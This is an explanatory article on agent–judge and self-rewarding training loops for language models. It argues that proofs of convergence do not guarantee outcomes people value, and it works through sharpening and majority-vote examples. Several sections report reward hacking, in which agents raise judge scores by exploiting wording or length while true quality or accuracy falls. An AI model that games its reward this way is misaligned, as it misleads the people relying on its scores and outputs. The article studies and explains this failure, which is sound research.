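# Why a convergent agent–judge training loop need not reward what humans want

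## What is an agent–judge training loop, and what does it mean for it to converge?

An agent–judge training loop trains an AI model, called the agent, using scores from a second program, called the judge. The agent produces responses to requests, and the judge gives each response a score, called its reward. The agent is usually a language model, which writes text by giving each possible next word a probability, and so gives some probability to every response it could make to a request. Researchers call this rule, from requests to probabilities over responses, a policy, and use "agent" and "policy" interchangeably. Training makes responses with high rewards more probable and the others less probable.

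Many judges are language models with written grading instructions. Others are reward models, networks that developers train on human choices between pairs of responses to give higher scores to the kind of response people picked. An agent can also grade its own work if prompted to.

Human utility, or U, is how good a response is by the standard of the people concerned, which is a different quantity from any judge's score. For most tasks, such as giving advice on a tenancy dispute, nobody can write U down as a formula, and asking people about every response during training would take too long, so the loop uses the judge's scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the true value of a response minus its score the "proxy gap", and describes reward hacking as what happens when training moves probability onto responses that score well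 while their true value falls.

An agent–judge training loop has converged when further rounds of training stop changing the agent and the judge. For some loops, mathematicians can prove in advance that this will happen. How much we can infer from such a proof about whether the agent will behave well depends on what a round of training does.

### One round, step by step

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built an early loop in which a single model plays both parts. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open language model from Meta, and first trained it on examples of requests with good answers and on examples of how to grade an answer. That gave them a model they called M1. A round then ran as follows:

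1. The model receives a new request and writes four different answers to it.
2. The same model, now with a grading prompt, gives each answer a score from 0 to 5. Because its grades vary from one attempt to the next, it grades each answer three times, and the average counts.
3. The answers with the highest and the lowest score form a pair.
4. A training procedure named direct preference optimization adjusts the model so that the better-scored answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the worse-scored one.

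The round produces M2, which writes and grades the answers used to train M3. So the judge changes along with the agent, although nobody trains it further in judging.

The model improved on the measures Yuan and colleagues cared most about. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 9.9% for M1 to 15.4% for M2 and 20.4% for M3. The model also became a somewhat better judge. On pairs of answers that people had already ranked, M1 agreed with the human ranking 78.7% of the time and M3 agreed 81.7% of the time. A small blind comparison, in which the researchers themselves were the raters, also showed improvement.

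However, the average answer more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, and evaluators are known to favour long answers. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on a test of school science questions and from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics. Yuan and colleagues attributed these declines to starting material that had little to do with such tests. They also had little of the loop to observe, since only two of the three iterations they counted used scores the model had given itself. They expected the gains to saturate in practice, and left open whether reward hacking could occur.

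### Frozen, self-judging and retrained judges

In the simplest arrangement, the judge is frozen. Developers collect human choices between responses from the starting model, fit a reward model to those choices, and then train the agent against that reward model without updating it. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models for chemistry, freezes its judge because a shifting reward can destabilize training, and because with a frozen judge any improvement must come from the agent.

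*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how a reward model becomes less accurate as the agent trains. The reward model was trained only on responses from the starting model, and the agent's responses look less and less like those. The score keeps rising while the quality people see stalls or declines. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward it predicted for the agent kept rising while the agent's actual game score plummeted.

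One response is to let the agent judge itself, as Yuan and colleagues did. Their judge improved only as a by-product, but later work trains the skill directly. In Meta-Rewarding, a successor method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model also grades its own grading and learns from those grades. The idea has reached large commercial models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, for tasks a simple program can't check, it replaced the separate reward model with the network being trained, which scores its own attempts against written criteria. The company says this network practises judging and answering together and needs only a small set of human annotations.

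The other approach is to keep a separate judge and retrain it as the agent changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies the simplest version. In each round, the current agent writes pairs of responses, human raters mark the better one in each pair, a new judge learns from those marks, and the agent trains against the new judge. In the paper's experiments, a much larger reward model stands in for the human raters.

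*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrains the judge on the same outputs that train the agent, which answers questions by searching for documents. Early in training, "did the agent search?" separates good attempts from bad ones. Once the agent always searches, that criterion no longer separates them, because the remaining mistakes are of other kinds, such as looking up the wrong person. The judge therefore writes new criteria for each step, and training pushes its step scores to add up to the true result, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. On one set of 500 questions, the agent got 42.8% right, compared with 38.0% when three fixed criteria replaced the new ones. The gain was smaller against an agent trained only on whether its final answers were right, which got 41.0%, or nine fewer questions.

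The other reason to use adaptive judges is the cost of human labels. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts one human preference label at a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten, and the same label from an AI model at under a cent. Collecting new human labels every round would keep the judge up to date, but few can afford that at scale. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the original human comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the agent is now more likely to write. With a small model that summarizes posts, their method raised the win rate over reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model standing in for human raters. Part of the gain came from another change. Standard training penalizes the agent for moving away from its starting version, while their method penalizes it for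 moving away from its latest version. In a single-run check, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and adding the retrained judge raised it to 71.7%.

### A round as a map, and what it is to converge

All three arrangements fit one description. Write π for the agent and J for the judge. After k rounds the loop is at the pair (πₖ, Jₖ), and one more round turns that pair into the next:

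(πₖ₊₁, Jₖ₊₁) = F(πₖ, Jₖ)

F stands for everything a round does: the requests it draws on, the training procedure, any human labels that come in. *LegalEvolver* (2026), a system for predicting court judgments, follows the formula almost literally. Each round starts from an agent and a bank of grading criteria, trains the agent with the criteria held still, and then revises the criteria in light of what the new agent does. With a frozen judge, F changes π and leaves J alone. When the model judges itself, π already determines J, so F simply turns one agent into the next. (Real training is noisier than this, since the agent samples its answers at random. F is best read as what a round would do with unlimited samples.)

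A fixed point is a pair that F leaves unchanged, so F(π, J) = (π, J). Convergence means that the pairs (πₖ, Jₖ) approach some fixed point as k grows. A loop need not have a fixed point, or converge to one if it does. NTNU's lecture notes *Banach’s Fixed Point Theorem and Applications* give two examples on the number line. The map that takes x to x + 1 has no fixed point, because it moves every number. The map that takes x to x has infinitely many, since it leaves every number where it is, and applying it repeatedly ends wherever you started.

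The standard way to rule out both cases is to show that the map is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two points closer together by at least some constant factor. In the lecture notes of O’Neil (2020), a map g on an interval is a contraction if there is a number L between 0 and 1 such that, for all x and y in the interval,

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

If g also never leads out of the interval, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeating g leads there from any start.

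Suppose, as a made-up example, that training changes only x, the share of the agent's answers that are long, and that each round takes x to 0.5x + 0.4. An agent that starts with 10% long answers goes to 45%, 62.5%, 71.25%, about 75.6%, and so on up towards 80%. An agent that starts with 100% long answers goes to 90%, 85%, 82.5%, and so on down towards the same 80%. The fixed point is x = 0.8, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8, and L is 0.5, so every round halves the remaining distance to it. After ten rounds, the first agent is within a tenth of a percentage point of 80%.

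A contraction can't have two fixed points, because a round would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. UConn's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem* gives this argument in full and shows that the step from one round to the next shrinks by at least the same factor each time. The theorem carries over from numbers to agent–judge pairs given a suitable measure of the distance between two pairs, such as the largest difference in any response's probability plus the largest difference in any score. Similar results already exist for self-judging models. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a contraction for a number that measures how little probability a model gives its own favourite answers.

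### Does it settle, where, and is that any good?

Whether the loop settles, where it settles, and whether that point is good by U are three separate questions. For the toy loop, we can fully answer the first two from the update rule, 0.5x + 0.4, which settles at 80% long answers. Whether 80% is good depends on how many long answers people want, and the rule doesn't take that into account. If short answers throughout would serve readers best, the loop would still converge to 80%, and just as fast.

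It is hard to tell even whether a real loop converges by watching it. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, and in most of their setups the gains shrank after the third, though a little reward hacking remained at the end. The loop may have been approaching a fixed point, or progress may have only slowed temporarily, and four rounds are too few to tell which.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse a loop in which each round multiplies the probability of every response by a factor that grows with its reward, and then refits the judge. The loop reaches a fixed point when further rounds change nothing. If one response the agent still produces had a higher reward than another, the next round would make it more common, so at any fixed point the judge must give all these responses the same score. This is true whether the responses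 are excellent or terrible. The result depends on the form of the update. Many real systems penalise the agent for straying from the starting model, which can hold it at a point where rewards still differ.

The strongest evidence on whether the loop converges to a good result comes from experiments with frozen judges, where changes in the judge can't explain the outcome. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares agents trained against judges that reason before scoring with agents trained against judges that don't. Both groups ended up with almost the highest reward possible, so their training curves look alike. But when a stronger model from outside the training graded the agents, those trained against reasoning judges had improved a great deal, while the others showed severe reward hacking. (The outside grader is itself a language model, so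 its grades still don't measure U directly.) *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which an automatic optimizer raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0% by finding wording that the judge's grading was sensitive to, without making the work any more precise.

A frozen judge doesn't have to fail like this. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the judge's score is the probability that an answer is correct, and the researchers adjusted these probabilities before training to match how often such answers were correct. The judge stayed accurate as the agent's answers changed during training. Over 25,600 answers per run, the average reward never rose above the share that were correct. The researchers could check this because every question had an answer key that the judge didn't see.

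## Why can a proof of convergence be silent about what humans want?

Like the toy loop, any loop that runs without using human utility will settle in the same place whatever people want. This is true even of loops far too complicated to solve by hand. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Human utility, U, does not appear in the update rule F, and the theorem about the loop assumes nothing about U.
2. If we replace U with some other utility, U′, every round still produces the same agent and the same judge, and the loop still ends at the same fixed point.
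3. For any fixed point, we can choose a U′ that rates it terribly. For instance, U′ could give 1 to whichever response the agent is least likely to write and 0 to every other response.
4. If the theorem implied that the fixed point scores well on U, it would equally imply that the fixed point scores well on this U′, which is false.
5. So the theorem can't imply that the fixed point scores well on U.

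Logicians show in the same way that a statement doesn't follow from a set of axioms, by finding a case where all the axioms hold but the statement is false. Replacing the utility doesn't show that the loop converges to a bad fixed point. The fixed point is excellent under some utilities, and U may be one of them, but we can't determine this from a proof about the dynamics alone.

If people label the agent's responses in every round, F depends on U, because people with different wants would give different labels. However, a proof of convergence typically needs only that a round is a contraction, which can be true even if the labellers are careless. A conclusion about U requires a further assumption about how well the labels track it.

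### The log-probability reward

Fu and colleagues set out to explain why self-rewarding loops, like the one that turned M1 into M3, improve without outside feedback. Their theorem is a good test of the argument because they present it as a guarantee about alignment.

In the loop they analyse, the model doesn't grade its answers with a prompt, as Yuan and colleagues' model did. The reward for a response y to a request x is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

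rₜ(y | x) = log πₜ(y | x)

A response with probability 0.5 gets a reward of about −0.69, and one with probability 0.1 gets about −2.30. So the more likely the model already was to write a response, the more reward it gets for it. Fu and colleagues take this reward from earlier work, including *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). In that paper, Huang, Block and colleagues chose it as perhaps the simplest objective available without external feedback. They also introduced the word "sharpening" for training that moves probability onto the responses a model is already most certain of.

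Otherwise, each round is much like a round in Yuan and colleagues' method. The model learns from pairs of its own responses to n requests, with a penalty for moving too far from its current version.

To track progress, Fu and colleagues define the policy condition number, κ, as 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response to a request, averaged over all requests. κ is 1 if that probability is always 1, and 2 if it is always 0.5. For long texts, κ can be very large. If the most likely next word never has a probability above 0.9, no 100-word response can have a probability above 0.9¹⁰⁰, so κ is at least about 37,000.

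The contraction they prove concerns this number. After T rounds,

κ_T ≤ κ* + qᵀ(κ₀ − κ*)

where κ* is a fixed value and q is roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)), which is below 1. (Fu and colleagues write U for κ*, which has nothing to do with human utility.) The symbol c stands for the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite response on any request in any round. From this they derive their main result, Theorem 5.3. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

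share of requests where π_T(y* | x) ≤ 1 − δ   ≲   (1 / γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here δ is a tolerance we choose, and γ measures the smallest gap between the model's top response and the runner-up. With δ = 0.1, the left side is the share of requests on which the final model gives y* a probability of 90% or less. The right side shrinks as n grows, and its last term shrinks with every round.

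Fu and colleagues define the "optimal response" y* as the one that maximises π_T(y | x). This is the response the final model is most likely to write, so it need not be the best answer to the request. A model that was certain of a false answer to every request would make the left side zero.

The theorem assumes that c and γ are above zero, that β (which controls how far one round may move the model) is small, and that the family of models contains the ideal result of a round. None of these assumptions involves the quality of a response, so the theorem holds unchanged if we replace U with any U′. Fu and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference" and serve to make the model internally consistent. They then describe a second stage in which performance improves as n grows, but the quantity that improves in the theorem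 is still the model's confidence in its own favourite response.

### What happens when a model squares its own probabilities

With unlimited samples and a perfectly flexible model, one round of this loop has an exact solution. The best trade-off between a reward r and the penalty for moving away multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales so that the total is 1. When r is log π, the factor e^(β log π) is just π^β, so

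πₜ₊₁(y | x) = πₜ(y | x)^(1+β) / Z

where Z is the rescaling constant. With β = 1, the model squares its own probabilities and rescales. (The appendix to the paper defines β the other way up, which gives a power of 1 + 1/β. At β = 1 the two agree. The theorem needs a small β, and on the appendix's definition that means a much higher power, so the favourite would win even faster than in the example below.)

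Suppose a tenant asks how many days a landlord has to return a deposit, and the model has three candidate answers: 14 days with probability 0.50, 21 days with probability 0.40 and 30 days with probability 0.10. The squares are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, which add up to 0.42. Dividing each by 0.42 gives about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. Further rounds go like this:

| Rounds | "14 days" | "21 days" | "30 days" | κ |
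|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 59.5% | 38.1% | 2.4% | 1.68 |
| 2 | 70.9% | 29.0% | 0.1% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 85.6% | 14.4% | 0.0% | 1.17 |
| 4 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.00 |

The calculation didn't use the correct answer. Over the same five rounds, the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 99.9% if the law gives landlords 14 days, but falls from 40% to 0.1% if it gives them 21. In both cases κ falls smoothly to 1, and someone watching only the rewards would see the same apparently successful curve.

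The example also shows why a contraction in κ is much less than a contraction in the agent. Take a second model that starts with 40% on 14 days and 50% on 21 days. The two models begin 10 percentage points apart on each of these answers and end almost 100 points apart, each sure of a different answer. A contraction would have brought them together. The squaring map in fact has seven fixed points for three answers, since it leaves any even split among one, two or three of them unchanged. What converges to a single value from any start without a tie for first place is κ, and κ carries no information about which answer won. Fu and colleagues conclude that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially. In this idealised loop it fades from the model's confidence, while the starting model alone decides the answer. (With real, finite samples, noise could tip a close contest the other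 way, which is no more reassuring.)

Even for confidence, the rounds after the first can at most halve the bound, which is less than appears possible from the formula. The minimum c covers every round, including round 0, so the starting model already gives each favourite a probability of at least c, and κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. The term that fades, √κ₀, is therefore no larger than the term that stays, 1/√c. The claim that iteration rescues a poor start thus depends on an assumption that limits how poor the start can be.

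The theorem establishes that, with enough examples per round, for nearly every request the final model will put nearly all its probability on one response. Finding a model's most likely response is generally a hard search problem, because the most likely first word may not begin the most likely full text. Huang and colleagues show that once a single response holds more than half the probability, taking the most likely next word each time will find it. So sharpening makes a model's most likely response easy to produce, which is useful if that response is good.

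### What the starting model already knows

There are decent reasons to expect that what humans want, U, often affects where a real loop ends up, even if U doesn't appear in F. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, much of which records what people believe, value and find helpful. If people wanted different things, they would have written different things, and the loop would have started from a different model. The replace-the-utility argument changes U while keeping the starting model fixed. This is a legitimate way to work out what a theorem implies, but it doesn't describe how models come about.

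Huang and colleagues build their account of self-improvement on this idea. They accept that a model can't create new information by training on its own output, but argue that this training can bring out knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. They acknowledge that this requires the most likely response to be "a useful form of hidden knowledge", which nothing guarantees in advance. As evidence, they report that when a small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, answered competition mathematics problems, its correct solutions tended to have noticeably higher probabilities than its incorrect ones.

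Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work out exactly what this assumption has to supply. Let π_α be the model whose probabilities are those of the starting model raised to the power α and rescaled, and let r* be any measure of true quality. Then

d/dα (average r* under π_α) = Cov(r*, log π)

with the covariance taken over responses drawn from π_α. If better responses tend to be likelier, a little more sharpening raises quality. If they tend to be less likely, it lowers quality by the same formula. The right side is a fact about a particular model and a particular r*, and someone has to go and measure it.

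Tomihari and Sato sampled with α = 4, without any training, from a 7-billion-parameter model that specialises in mathematics. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 50.8% to 71.4%. When they did the same with a network whose weights were random, its reward, the average log-probability per word or word fragment, rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but its accuracy stayed at zero. In an experiment close to the replace-the-utility argument, they kept the sampling method and scored the results with made-up rewards, some positively correlated with the model's log-probabilities and some negatively. The gain from sharpening rose roughly linearly with the covariance between the reward and the log-probabilities.

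These results concern moderate sharpening, though, and convergence takes it to the limit. A power of 4 is only two rounds of squaring. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, examine stronger sharpening for tasks where each response is either right or wrong. At any given power α, more sharpening helps if the correct responses have a higher average log-probability than the incorrect ones. As α grows without limit, however, all the probability goes to either the likeliest correct response or the likeliest incorrect one, whichever is likelier.

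A loop can improve at first and still converge to the wrong answer. Suppose a model has three correct ways of answering a question, each with a probability of 18%, one wrong answer at 20%, and thirteen other wrong answers at 2% each. It is right 54% of the time. After one round of squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, it is right 68% of the time, because the thirteen unlikely answers have almost vanished. But the most likely single response is the wrong answer that started at 20%, and further rounds concentrate probability on it. Accuracy falls to 66%, 56%, 36% and, after the fifth round, 9%, and continues towards zero. Anyone who stopped after the first round would report that self-rewarding worked, even though a proof that the loop converges would show that the improvement doesn't last.

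Xiao and colleagues found such differences between questions when they tried powers from 1 to 16 on 20 mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked only at 16 on one problem, was already perfect at 2 on another, and peaked somewhere in between on others. They propose choosing the power separately for each question. Because this has to be done without knowing which responses are correct, they use agreement among the model's sampled answers as a stand-in, which replaces one assumption about the model with another. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) uses a proof sketch to show that rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers would still pull it towards a single response. The sketch covers several rewards that rise with confidence.

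Training on log-probabilities also seems riskier than sampling with them. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compares the two on 3-billion-parameter models. Sharpening while the model answers could compete with training on a true task reward, but training the model to maximise its original log-probabilities was "highly unstable".

Mathematics may also be a favourable case, since a problem usually has one correct answer and many of the ways to reach it are standard. Good writing is often less predictable than bad writing. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that, in open-ended text, rewarding a model for its own confidence creates a "triviality bias", a drift towards bland and obvious text. Predictable text might suit a tenant who wants a clear explanation of the rules on deposits, but for someone who wants a good short story, the covariance could easily have the opposite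 sign.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that supports a stronger version of the optimistic view. According to the proof, any language model trained to predict the next word already contains a general reward model, which one can read off from its internal scores. If that were true without conditions, a self-judging loop would have U built in from the start. But the proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts. Some human writing fits that description, but much of it is mistaken, careless or written to sell something. The assumption also has to specify the goal for which the demonstrations are near-optimal, and U enters the argument through that choice. The assumption may be reasonable for a given model and task, but analyzing the loop can't confirm it.

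A loop's consistency with its own evidence also can't confirm that it rewards what humans want. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports an experiment with three loops that repeatedly update on evidence they have accepted. One trained only on its own output, while the other two accepted evidence after an independent check. All three agreed perfectly with their accepted evidence in every cycle, so that measure did not distinguish them. On an external test, the loop that trained on its own output hardly improved, and the two with independent checks finished about 45 and 46 percentage points ahead of it.

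## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

The most common way to reward a model for agreeing with itself is to hold a vote. The model writes several responses to each question, and a program extracts their final answers. Every response that ends in the most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, because it needs no answer key and can therefore run on the questions a model is given in use. They also call the most common answer the majority answer, even when it has far fewer than half the votes.

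Like the log-probability reward, the vote depends only on the model's own probabilities, but it counts final answers instead of whole texts, which can change the winner. In the earlier example, three correct responses had probabilities of 18% each and a wrong one had 20%, so repeated squaring favoured the wrong one. If the three correct responses give the same final answer, a vote adds their probabilities and the correct answer wins with 54%.

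The early gains can be large. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model whose majority answers were right on 66.4% of 500 competition problems before this kind of training and 85.2% after.

### Why the majority answer takes over

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, by Bingxiang He and colleagues, proves where the loop ends up on a single question. Let p be the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the exact solution of a round multiplies the probability of every such response by e^(1/β) and then rescales, so

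p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and 84% in the first three rounds and passes 99.8% in the tenth.

The theorem states that p tends to 1 at a geometric rate, so the model ends up giving only the answer that led the first vote. Its different ways of reaching that answer keep their starting proportions. The proof requires the majority answer to stay the same from round to round and each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution. The main statement requires only that p rise every round, which would allow p to stall short of 1, but the proof in the appendix uses the stronger condition. If every update reaches the exact solution, the remaining gap, 1 − p, is eventually multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each round. Neither assumption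 depends on which answer is correct, so the theorem holds whether the majority is right or wrong.

He and colleagues checked this by training a small model on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. At the start, the most common answer to each problem made up between 7% and 15% of the samples. After 50 steps, the same answer made up between 98.5% and 99.8%.

For this reason, *PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes majority voting as an extreme form of sharpening. The paper's method trains a model towards its starting probabilities raised to a fixed power, so the sharpening stops short of certainty. The paper reports that, on reasoning tasks, this method matches or beats training with an answer key.

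### Two answers and three samples

The simplest case shows where the pull towards the majority comes from. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, mainly study models that reward each other, but they first work out what happens when one model rewards itself. Suppose a question has a right answer with probability p and a wrong answer with probability 1 − p, and the model writes three responses per update. The training method, GRPO, scores each response relative to the average of its group. There are three cases:

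- All three responses agree. They get the same reward, so nothing changes.
- Two are right and one is wrong, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p). The vote is correct, and the log-odds of the right answer, log(p/(1 − p)), rise by η√2/3, where η is the learning rate.
- One is right and two are wrong, which happens with probability 3p(1 − p)². The vote is wrong, and the log-odds fall by η√2/3.

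The average change in the log-odds is therefore

η(√2/3) · [3p²(1 − p) − 3p(1 − p)²] = √2·η·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

dp/dt = √2·η·p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1)

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except the last is positive, so whether p rises or falls depends only on whether it is above or below one half. For a question that starts at p = 0.4, p falls to 0, and for one that starts at 0.6, it rises to 1 at the same speed. At p = 0.5 the average change is zero, but any small deviation grows.

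Yang and colleagues prove that the direction is the same for any odd number of samples, three or more. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) independently derives the same formula for the log-odds, apart from a constant, and shows that with three samples the usual variants of the update change only the speed.

Here p approaches 0 or 1 more slowly than geometrically. When p is close to 0, dp/dt is roughly −√2·η·p², so p shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Progress slows because nearly every vote is unanimous by then, and unanimous votes change nothing. The slowdown violates the fixed-fraction assumption in He and colleagues' theorem, but p still converges to the same end point.

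Taking more samples doesn't help when the model is more likely to get a question wrong than right, because a larger vote picks the model's most likely answer more reliably. If the probability of a correct answer is p = 0.4, a vote among three samples picks the wrong answer 65% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound that implies a vote among 500 samples picks it at least 99.99% of the time.

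### Accuracy over many questions

Suppose the model trains on many such questions, and that training on one has no effect on the others. Before training, its accuracy is the average of p over the questions. After training, p is 1 wherever it started above one half and 0 wherever it started below, so accuracy is the share of questions that started above one half. Each question on the right side gains 1 − p, and each question on the wrong side loses p. The balance can go either way:

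| Starting p | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 on every question | 55% | 100% |
| 0.45 on every question | 45% | 0% |
| 0.6 on 60% of questions, 0.3 on the rest | 48% | 60% |
| 0.9 on half the questions, 0.2 on the rest | 55% | 50% |

The last row is an example from Yang and colleagues. In all four rows, the average reward approaches 1.

With more than two possible answers, the right answer can win a vote with less than half the probability, as long as it is more likely than any single wrong answer. A right answer at 30% wins easily if the wrong answers are scattered, as they often are when the answer is a number. This helps explain why voting does well in mathematics. It would do worse on questions with a popular misconception, where many of the wrong answers are the same.

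If training on one question had no effect on the others, rewarding a model for agreeing with its majority answers could at best raise the accuracy of its single answers to that of its original majority vote. An experiment by He and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a reward for confidence instead of a vote. On 22 of them, training did not change whether the model's top answer was correct. But the mathematics model that Wilson and colleagues cite exceeded the limit, with a higher average accuracy after training than its majority vote had before. Training on one question must therefore affect the model's answers to others, and it can make those answers better or worse.

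### Exploration can keep a correct answer alive

An obvious remedy is to add exploration, meaning any extra term in the training that keeps the probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how much of it a loop needs. They take one question with n possible answers and a smoother relative of the vote, in which the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it. They then add a pull of strength c towards giving every answer the same probability. If zᵢ is the model's score for answer i, which sets its probability pᵢ, the scores move according to

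dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

where S, the sum of all the squared probabilities, is the average reward. The first term raises answers with above-average agreement, and the second works against it. The outcome depends on c:

- If c is below 1/n, which is 0.1 for ten answers, nearly every start ends with one dominant answer. By their Corollary 4.5, this is the answer that had the highest probability at the start. With ten answers and c = 0.05, it ends up with about 95%.
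- If c is between 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)), or between 0.1 and 0.28 for ten answers, the start decides whether any answer dominates. At c = 0.2, with the other nine answers level, a leader that starts above about 24% ends up near 76%. If it starts lower, all ten answers end up at 10%.
- If c is higher still, every start ends with all the answers equally likely, and the model is guessing.

In these cases, a correct answer in second place never overtakes a wrong one in first. To do so, it would have to become equally probable at some point, but any rule that treats all answers alike gives equally probable answers identical updates, so the two would stay tied. The same argument covers entropy bonuses, which reward uncertainty, and bonuses for rare answers. Correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that treats the correct answer differently from the others.

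Hwang and Hwang tested a bonus for rare answers on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 128 competition problems chosen so that the model's majority answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without the bonus, the model had settled on one answer for between 66% and 79% of the problems that were not already settled at the start, compared with at most 2% with the bonus. At least one of 32 samples was correct on 71.0% of problems with the bonus and 56.1% without it.

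The bonus also limited how much training improved accuracy on a single try. Accuracy rose from 35.4% before training to 36.5% with the bonus and 48.1% without it. Keeping correct answers among the samples is useful only to someone who can pick them out. When a separately trained reward model chose the best of 32 samples, it got 56.9% right with the bonus, 52.6% without it, and 60.3% with samples from the model before training.

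### Close races and lost answers

These calculations use average updates, but a real update depends on a few random samples. When two answers start almost level, a few chance votes can put the runner-up ahead permanently. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens. If the model can adjust each answer separately, the runner-up's chance of winning depends on the starting gap divided by the square root of the training step size, so smaller steps favour the starting leader. In one example with ten options, two close leaders and eight samples per vote, the runner-up wins 30% of the time.

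They also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided when one answer reached 95%. In the sets they trained for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached that mark, and no other answer later took the lead on any of them. Using measurements made before training, they could forecast the winning answer more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. The assumption that the majority answer never changes is therefore only roughly right. There are exceptions early in training and on close questions, where chance makes some correct answers win and others lose.

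In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked how models performed on individual problems during training. Taken together, the three models could already solve 44.5% of the problems. They learned to solve 0.7% and got worse on 21.6%. Most of the decline was in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which got worse on 53.8% of the problems in one benchmark and learned to solve 0.2%. For the strongest, Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%.

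Correct answers made up 41.1% of the Llama model's samples while the votes were still changing and 3.3% after they had settled. These figures can only describe the problems that went wrong, because the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. That average hid large losses on individual problems. But many of the 53.8% of problems that lost accuracy probably lost only part of it, since the model couldn't have scored above 46.2% if they had all fallen to zero.

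On the problems that ended badly, the correct answer was winning about 58% of the votes early in training, although the single-question theory says that a correct answer with a clear lead should win. Some of these answers probably had narrow leads and lost by chance, especially since Lin and colleagues selected the problems by outcome, but chance seems unlikely to explain all the losses. All the questions share one network, so an update for one question also changes the answers to the others.

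Lin and colleagues reduced the damage without an answer key. Their method tracks how often each problem's majority answer changes and weakens or skips updates that look risky. This cut the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

In long training runs, accuracy often rises and then falls. If training on one question didn't affect answers to others, accuracy would instead level off at that of the starting majorities. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on votes matched or beat training with the answer key. Later, the vote reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of rewards that agreed with the answer key both fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of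 samples. Nearly every setting ended in decline, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. Yang et al. saw a similar late collapse in a 7-billion-parameter model.

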